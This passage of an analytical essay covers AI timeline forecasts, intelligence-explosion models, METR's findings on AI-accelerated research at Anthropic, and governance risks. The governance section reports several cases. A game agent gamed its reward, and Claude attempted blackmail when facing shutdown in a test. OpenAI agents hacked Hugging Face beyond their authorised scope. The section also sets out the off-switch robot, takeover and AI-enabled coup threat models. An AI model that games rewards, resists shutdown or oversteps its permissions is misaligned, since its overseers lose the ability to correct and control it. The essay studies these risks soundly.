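The waiting time depends on how long the horizon takes to double. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. In January 2026 it found 89 days for the period since 2024, and Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated about four months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which also means doubling every three to four months.

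| Doubling time | Wait for a one-month horizon at 50% success | The same at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The middle column gives dates from March 2027 to spring 2028, counting from May 2026. These dates depend on several assumptions, despite looking precise.

The most important assumption is that succeeding half the time is good enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The first is almost 11 times the second. If that ratio stays the same, reaching a given horizon at 80 per cent success takes another 3.4 doublings, which doubles the wait, as the last column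 shows. Many employers would want a success rate above 80 per cent before leaving a worker unsupervised on a month-long task.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval is 8.5 to 55 hours, and with a four-month doubling time, that range alone means the wait could be anywhere from 6 to 17 months instead of 14.

A further assumption is that a long test task resembles a month in a job. METR's tasks are tidy and come with complete instructions. A month of real work consists largely of short pieces that depend on one another, on colleagues and on things nobody wrote down. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises METR's care in building its original tasks but thinks it was a mistake to rank their difficulty by how long they take people. If he is right, a model could reach 167 hours on METR's scale without being much closer to doing an employee's job. Second Thoughts' *Finally,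 A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar argument in 2025, when people were citing the first version of the graph as proof that AGI would come within five years.

Extrapolation also assumes that the trend will stay steady. The LessWrong post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing the share of computation they spend on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, and they cannot keep increasing that share once it is a large part of the total. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well straight and bending trend lines predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

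A change of pace matters less than one might expect, because the wait covers only 3.4 doublings. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20 per cent longer than the last, the wait is about 17 months. If each takes 10 per cent less time than the last, it is about 12 months. An error about what the tasks measure could easily matter more than either change of pace.

### How have earlier forecasts turned out?

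Some of the founders of AI were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, whose chess forecast was off by thirty years, also wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both men knew the subject as well as anyone, so expertise does not guarantee an accurate forecast.

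Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the record more systematically in 2012. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them more than half a century old. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that few will remember to check. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and predictions current in 2012 looked much like those that had already failed.

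This record is biased because a forecast with an early date can be proved wrong long before one with a late date. Someone who said in 1970 that human-level AI would take 200 years may have been just as wrong as Simon, but nobody can show it yet. Short-term forecasts of AI test scores allow a fairer comparison, and they have often underestimated progress.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score an AI would achieve by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Their central forecast was about 13 per cent, but the actual score was about 50 per cent. In the 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues, superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it an 8.6 per cent chance. Systems from OpenAI and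 Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

Even some well-informed forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that METR's own staff had not expected the acceleration they found at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance to benchmark trends accelerating as they did.

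People expect general intelligence too soon and test results too late. These errors are compatible because tests turned out to be easier to pass, and to require less general ability, than people thought. A forecaster who underestimated how soon AI would pass a benchmark should probably shorten their timeline for other benchmarks by a lot, and their timeline for AI replacing employees by less.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, has proved wrong in both directions within two years. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. Many readers took this as a prediction for 2027, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year. A year can be the most likely one and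 still have only a 20 per cent chance. Some other co-authors had medians in the early 2030s.

By the start of 2026 the scenario looked too fast. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports that Kokotajlo admitted things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly, and that the risk expert Malcolm Murray said many people had pushed their dates back after seeing how uneven AI performance was. The project graded its own work and found that progress had run at about 65 to 75 per cent of the forecast pace, so a year of the scenario takes 16 to 18 months. But in November the same forecasters calculated that, if METR's estimate was right, the speed-up from using AI in research was five months ahead of the scenario.

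I think the project deserves credit for publishing numbers and grading them, which most people with opinions on the subject never do. But within twelve months its main dates moved later by several years and then earlier again, so the group should expect the next year's evidence to move them by years too.

### What can a policymaker take from a date?

Which date to use depends on the purpose. An official worried about cyberattacks should look at forecasts of AI that can take over AI research, and one planning pensions for builders should look at forecasts of full automation of labor (FAOL).

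The chance of an early arrival is often more useful than the median forecast. Suppose a minister thinks there is one chance in five that the AI Futures Project is roughly right. She takes the project's probability that all white-collar work will be automated before 2028 to be 50 per cent, and would put it at 5 per cent if the project is wrong. Her overall probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14 per cent. Although she thinks the project is probably wrong, she still has to take that chance seriously, because the automation might happen before the next election.

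These forecasts also depend on what governments do. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so if governments slowed it because the forecast alarmed them, a later arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong. Still, as thezvi points out, a plan that fails if the crucial events happen after 2027 is not a good plan.

None of these methods has a good enough record to justify naming a year with confidence or being sure that it is decades away. The 2016 committee's forecast of "at least decades" had no better method behind it than these.

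## Would machines that matched people soon surpass them?

Many people who expect superintelligence believe that machines can surpass human ability and that they would do so soon after matching it. There is good evidence that machines can surpass human ability, but the evidence about how quickly they would do so is much weaker.

### Is human ability a ceiling?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. A data centre has neither constraint. Physics must limit what machines can do, but that limit is very unlikely to fall exactly at the human level.

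A machine could also surpass people without thinking any better than they do. If it had the abilities of a good engineer but worked ten times as fast, it would finish ten years' work in one. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from scratch, whereas a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its hardware allows. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, while current models can work with several books' worth of text, although they are bad at retaining what they learn from one job to the next.

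Chess programs have beaten the best human players for almost thirty years. The magazine Mother Jones describes the leading AI models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. The description is roughly right for finding proofs, but an expert still chose the approach that led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A better reason to expect a ceiling is that language models learn from human writing, and a perfect imitator of people would write no better than people do. But developers also train models by rewarding success, which requires no human example. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing only against itself, and beat one of the strongest existing programs. This method needs a reliable way to measure success. In diplomacy or philosophy, people have to judge the answers, and training may become much harder once they cannot tell an excellent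 answer from one that only looks excellent. Machines may far surpass people in some fields and stay near human level in others.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes people at all intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

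Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Even for a machine that designs better than any person, each improvement might be harder than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or research runs short of another input. Good also began with a machine already far more intelligent than people, so he did not explain how AI would get there from human level.

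In 2010, Chalmers used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

It follows that there will be AI++. As in his emulation argument, each premise allows for something getting in the way.

Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that AI will probably come from an "extendible" method, one that its developers can improve to get a more intelligent system. For example, they can improve a training method by adding data, hardware or better algorithms. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust the process to get something much cleverer. The premise is less secure if the first AI is a copy of a brain that nobody understands, though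 even then the copy might run faster than the original.

Premise 3 repeats Good's step. Each system creates a more intelligent successor, and enough of these steps lead to AI++. This requires gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation's improvement is instead only half as large as the last, falling from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the improvements never stop, but together they add only about 21 per cent. Chalmers recognised that such diminishing returns could defeat the argument.

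He also used "soon after" to mean within decades. Someone can accept all three premises and still expect AI to move beyond human level gradually, over a period long enough for several changes of government.

### How does the feedback model work?

Economists have a simple way to express the dispute about speed, adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 model of research and growth. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power for the same result. Let R be the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant,

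growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows if β is above zero.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The formula becomes

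growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Better AI software does the work of more researchers, but the problems left to solve are harder. The ratio r = λ/β measures which effect is stronger. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1, even with no human holding it back.

With β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of A takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, ten doublings, which multiply A by about a thousand, take just under six years. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, and ten doublings take about 30 years. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so it must stop applying at some point.

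In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed studies of past software progress and concluded that r could well be above 1. In a follow-up, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a median of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated that if AI fully automated AI research, there was about a 60 per cent chance that better software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Their range for r includes values at which progress would slow down and values at which it would keep accelerating, so the 60 per cent estimate depends heavily on judgement.

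### What does the formula leave out?

AI research requires experiments, which run on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and nearly all the rest for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same, many researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

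How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. In a standard formula that gives researchers and computing power equal weight, multiplying the researchers by 100 while computing power stays fixed raises research output about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2, because clever researchers can get by with fewer experiments. If the elasticity is 0.5, output does not quite double, and adding even more researchers would never double it.

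Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two opposite results. When they counted computing power in the ordinary way, the elasticity was about 2.6, so computing power would not be much of a bottleneck. It fell to about zero when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models, in which case a shortage of chips would stop an explosion. Which result is right depends on whether small experiments can reveal what works in large models, and four companies' records are too little data to settle that.

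Slow steps would also limit the pace of research. A training run may last for months, and a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster still has to wait for it to finish. Some tasks may need people, perhaps because AI lacks the judgement to choose a research direction. If people have to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, automating the rest can make the whole at most ten times as fast.

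Automation may also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing a model needs, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI reduced the computing for that process to nothing, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

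Other omitted factors make acceleration more likely. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, so the stock of chips would not stay fixed. This feedback is slower than the software feedback because it requires building factories and power stations.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. When they relax the assumption that AI does all the research, progress sustains itself only if the product of three quantities is above 1: r, how much a given improvement in software raises a model's capabilities, and how much a given rise in capabilities adds to research effort.

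They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In these units the condition is

r · 6.5 · u > 1,

where u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point, and 6.5 is roughly the number of points gained when A rises by a factor of 2.7. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The condition is therefore met if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point.

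To estimate the actual value, they compared two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI helped researchers little at the time of the earlier model, and used a later report from Anthropic's staff of a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent. They concluded that progress was not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback appeared to be getting stronger.

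This conclusion depends on some very uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so a fourfold gain would be enough. But the fourfold figure is probably much too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a guess in April 2026 that AI had sped up the work of Anthropic's staff by a factor of about 1.55. That comes to less than 3 per cent per point, which is below the threshold under either estimate of software efficiency.

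### What did METR find inside Anthropic?

The best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI development at one company comes from METR's November report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. They concluded that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had very roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

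METR, as quoted by thezvi, was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. Buying more chips would have been the most obvious explanation other than AI assistance. But Epoch AI's analysis of industry-wide trends found that the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found a one-off jump when these models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. METR itself thought that causes other than AI assistance had probably played a large part in late 2025.

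Including the newest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Outsiders who relied on released products could therefore underestimate how fast the company was moving. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that it "overall understates the level of acceleration".

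Anthropic's researchers still mostly use AI as an assistant. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that it had little confidence in this conclusion. Its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

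Employees using the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. When writing about its own survey in May, METR (2026) noted that people had overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

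Even if researchers did become 12 times as productive, progress might only roughly double. By one estimate, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes to progress in the same proportion, and other inputs stay fixed, making researchers 12 times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3.

A different estimate comes from counts of computer code. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from standard economic models that each researcher's output had therefore more than doubled, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. That is a large assumption, because language models often write more code than a task needs. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

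Anthropic's redactions make all this hard to judge. McCandlish argued that publishing the missing evidence would show competitors how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial interests.

METR depends on Anthropic for access, and Mother Jones reports that one co-author declined a job offer from the company during the project. Still, there is little reason to think METR just repeats what Anthropic wants to hear. It takes no payment from AI companies and has criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

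OpenAI published its own research on the subject on 18 November. On a measure similar to METR's main one, it found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress, even though many of its employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If heavy use of AI reliably doubled the pace of research, one would expect similar results at OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps Anthropic uses AI better, or perhaps, as METR warned, Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow.

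A doubling in the pace of progress also might not lead to further increases. Anthropic might go from one year of progress per year to two and stay there. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that would require the pace to keep rising steeply after it doubled.

### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic publishes an index of how far its models have automated its AI research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

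Claude's share of research work may overstate its contribution to progress. It may have taken over the most routine quarter of the research, and the last few per cent may contain the decisions on which everything else depends. Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at such decisions. When Anthropic compared human researchers' choices with those of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its models of 2025. Anthropic calls the stage at which agents could build and train their own successors "closing the loop", and gives no date for it.

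On 28 September, 22 researchers published a paper on the possible automation of AI research. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have warned about AI for years, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, which is trying to automate this research. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both critics of the AI industry and people within it are therefore considering the idea, though their involvement doesn't make the extrapolations more reliable.

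### What do the critics say?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that people who predict an intelligence explosion have far too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that research can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and that enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in what computers can do.

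Computer chips are a standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density in 2014 as in 1971. But density doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r in the feedback model was about 5. At that value, chip design would have sped up dramatically if chips had been able to do their designers' work. Thorstad is right that improvements get harder, but an explosion requires only that the supply of research grow faster than the difficulty. His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because a factory still has to be ready to make a better chip.

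Ramez Naam made a related argument in 2014, pointing out that Intel already used thousands of engineers and a huge number of computers to design better computers, and no intelligence explosion followed. The natural reply is that Intel's computers did very little of the engineers' thinking, so better chips added only slightly to research effort, whereas AI could do much more of that thinking. Naam raised a stronger objection in September 2026, when he looked for signs of an explosion in OpenAI's results on real research tasks and found that the results were flat. OpenAI's November findings fit his view better than METR's findings at Anthropic do.

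The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea more sharply. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that many key innovations are missing. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets companies claim their models will find those innovations without explaining how.

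Newport is right that a company cannot fill a gap in its knowledge by assuming a future machine will fill it. But by September 2026 companies and their critics were measuring how much AI contributed to research, so the idea was no longer only rhetoric. His objection is more convincing when applied to the kind of progress AI makes. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at mathematics, coding and improving algorithms, but not at most other economically valuable work. Models could then surpass every human programmer while still lacking the inventions Newport thinks are necessary. Narrow progress might also lead to one of those inventions, such as a way for models to learn efficiently on the job.

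### Which measurements would decide it?

The most useful experiment would randomly assign research teams at an AI company a newer or an older model and compare their progress. This would measure u directly, instead of relying on people's impressions of their own productivity. Randomly assigning extra staff or computing power would help resolve the conflict between Whitfill and Wu's two results. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much cheaper version: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

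Companies could also publish how quickly their software efficiency improves, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments, data and running AI systems that do research. No public data exist on how much they spend running such systems. If efficiency gains kept accelerating while spending on people and chips grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining feedback. If the pace of improvement doubled and then levelled off, that would be evidence against it. These figures would also help in judging the proposed waiting periods on self-improvement, because the effect of a few months' delay depends heavily on how fast AI is improving.

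McCandlish's worry about giving competitors a road map applies to details of training methods much more than to a spending share or a yearly growth rate. A rival would learn very little from those figures about how to build a better model.

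## Why is this said to change what governance must deal with?

Governments mostly learn to regulate a technology from its failures. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other, and Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers put a Comet in a tank, pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate thousands of flights, and found that metal fatigue had torn the fuselage open. The manufacturer then strengthened the design. People noticed the harm, traced it to a particular product and corrected the mistake before many more passengers flew, partly because the investigators understood aircraft about as well as the designers did.

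CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, adds that officials usually regulate particular uses, as they do when they approve a drug for one disease. That is hard with a model that writes software, advises patients and operates other programs. OpenAI went further in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), arguing that society "can't just be reactive" about a technology that might threaten human existence. It thought the ordinary approach was good enough for that year's AI systems.

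People who want special treatment for human-level or superhuman AI give several separate reasons, some of which would hold even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Could people still correct the machines?

The best-known reason is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off the AI systems that affect them. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) defend versions of the following argument.

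1. Developers will build AI systems that pursue goals and are far more capable than people.
2. Developers do not know how to give such a system exactly the goals they intend.
3. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and gaining resources.
4. A system far more capable than its overseers could prevent them from correcting it.

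If all four are true, the first serious mistake might be impossible to undo, and nobody could learn from it as engineers learned from the Comet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on this problem for many years, draws the starkest conclusion. In *The Problem* (2024), it says it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

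A small example supports premise 2. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for its score. The program learned to score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, and it never finished the race. For premise 3, Russell imagines a robot that has to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

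The evidence for premise 4 is only indirect. HotNews' *Șeful unei companii de top din Silicon Valley* describes a laboratory test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive. Anthropic designed the test to see how models react to the threat of being switched off, so it shows that a model can attempt blackmail, but not that the attempt would work on real people. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that several AI agents also acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, including OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. These cases show that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within limits. They do not show that the agents had lasting aims of their own or that people could no longer stop them.

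Russell's remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues imagined a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. In a simplified version, the action does 10 units of good with probability p and 10 units of harm otherwise. Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) on average. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth

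10[p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q] = 10(p − q).

The robot should therefore wait when q < 1 − p, that is, when the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would by going ahead. A robot that is 60 per cent sure should defer to anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but one that is rightly 99 per cent sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Uncertainty gives a machine a good reason to accept correction only while people judge better than it does.

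### Does intelligence bring power, or a wish for it?

Yann LeCun rejects the idea that machines would want to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank, and that nobody has to build such a drive into a machine. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has mocked the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* who quote that phrase reply that he has missed premise 3, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Russell's robot, for example, has a reason to disable its off switch even though it has no interest in rank.

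This is a good answer to the objection that the argument depends on human-like ambition. But premise 3 applies much less strongly to a system that answers one question and stops than to one that pursues a goal for months. Alexander Turner and colleagues supported the premise by proving that, under certain conditions, the best possible strategies tend to involve gaining and keeping power, but trained systems do not follow the best possible strategies. How far the premise applies depends on what developers build, and they are building agents that work for longer and longer because customers will pay for them.

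Pinker raised another objection in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, in the autumn of 2026. He argued that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He rejected the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a convincing reason why progress should stop just short of human intelligence. According to Alexander, Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and GPT-4 then did this easily. He added that models which translate better also tend to write better sonnets and make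 better forecasts, much as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

Alexander is right about the record, and "intelligence" is a reasonable word for abilities that rise together. But intelligence is not the same as power. The best chess program will lose to a decent amateur if it starts with only its king and two pawns. The commentator Richard Hanania has argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, which he discusses with Pinker in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. If they are right, a very clever system with no money, no network connection and no helpers might not be able to do much.

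But people are not keeping AI systems in that position. Companies give agents passwords, payment details and permission to change software, because agents are much less useful without them. The objection implies that the danger depends on access, which governments can regulate.

In 2023 Pinker also complained that arguments for an AI catastrophe pile up "one dubious assumption after another", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Long arguments do deserve suspicion. If each of the four premises above independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. This is a strong reason to doubt anyone who is certain of disaster, but the possibility still deserves attention, since few governments would accept a 6 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster.

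### Who can judge a mind they cannot follow?

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that even if the control problem were solved and an AI tried its best to govern well, existing theories of authority could not justify its rule, because they assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls thought that citizens must be able to assess the reasons for using power over them. Philip Pettit held that people are unfree whenever somebody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. They can control that power only if they can recognise an abuse of it. Joseph Raz allowed people to follow an authority whose reasoning they do not understand, but only if they can judge its record.

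Overseers have often known less than the people they oversee. Central bankers, for example, know more about money than most legislators do. Rost argues that legislators, with help from their own economists, can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's head and appoint somebody else. One of these checks can be weak while the others remain strong. If three independent checks each miss one abuse in five, all three miss the same abuse less than 1 per cent of the time. But all three depend on overseers being able to evaluate what they oversee. If overseers lose that ability, the checks fail together, and the chance that an abuse gets past all three rises to 20 per cent or more.

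To test this, he imagined a superintelligent system with a limited job, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. People could override it, and its mandate would lapse unless they renewed it. He applied six requirements drawn from political theory and AI safety research, and concluded that the system would fail four of them however people designed it. Better institutions might fix two of the failures. For example, several AI systems could check one another so that everything did not depend on one. Fixing the other two, the failures of public justification and of freedom from domination, would require new political theory.

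Rost distinguishes reasoning that people have not been allowed to see from reasoning they could not follow even if they saw it. COMPAS, a program that scored how likely defendants were to reoffend, raised the first problem because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the scores to inform a sentence but not to determine it. Disclosing the method would largely have solved the first problem, but disclosure would not help if no human could follow the reasoning.

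One could object that people can judge such a system by its results, but this is most promising for narrow jobs with a clear measure of success. People could verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without following Claude's reasoning, for example, because everyone had agreed in advance on what the proof had to establish. No such agreement exists about what makes a good housing policy. A superintelligent government might also influence the statistics people used to judge it. Rost himself suggests restricting AI authority to areas where outcomes can be assessed.

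He also considers the objection that his test is rigged because it applies democratic standards to something defined as beyond democratic understanding. He replies that the same standards gave mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely met the standard for accountability. This only partly answers the objection, because he defines a "radical" gap in ability as one large enough to break the usual checks, which makes it nearly true by definition that such a gap breaks them. The open question is whether real AI systems will ever create a gap that large, or whether people, helped by ordinary AI, will keep enough understanding to object.

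### What if the machines obey?

Even perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous, because a few people could use it to take over a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to do these people's jobs would take away this protection. A head of government could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a widely used model to serve his own interests. A small group could keep to itself the best systems for planning and hacking.

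MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think this danger would arrive before that of machines seizing power on their own. A takeover would surely be easier for an AI system with help from people who already had some power.

Automation could proceed one unit or department at a time, with each step saving money or matching a rival's forces. This weakens the sceptical reply that no sensible legislature would put an army under one person's software. Sceptics can also reply that opponents would have AI too, but it would protect them only if it were nearly as good. Under this argument, a legislature has a definite outcome to prevent, even without superintelligence. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and instead fears the "technofascists" who control the software.

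It is hard to guard against disobedient machines and power-hungry people at once. A model that follows every order is easy to correct, but it will also obey a president who orders it to break the constitution. If it instead refused improper orders, a coup would be harder, but the model would have to judge which orders are improper, and its developer would have shaped that judgement. In a television interview in November 2025, reported by HotNews, Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions and, when asked who had elected him and Altman, answered that nobody had.

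### What would states owe people they no longer need?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of human power in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that requires neither a coup nor a rebellion by machines. Firms and states serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and fighting, a state could get its revenue from AI companies and would lose much of its practical reason to keep the public healthy, educated and content. Competition would push firms and states to replace people even if they all disliked the result.

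A growing economy would not automatically solve this problem. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of a national income of 100. If AI triples national income but cuts the wage share to 10 per cent, total wages fall from 60 to 30. The rest goes to the owners of capital and land, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that ownership is already much more unequal than income.

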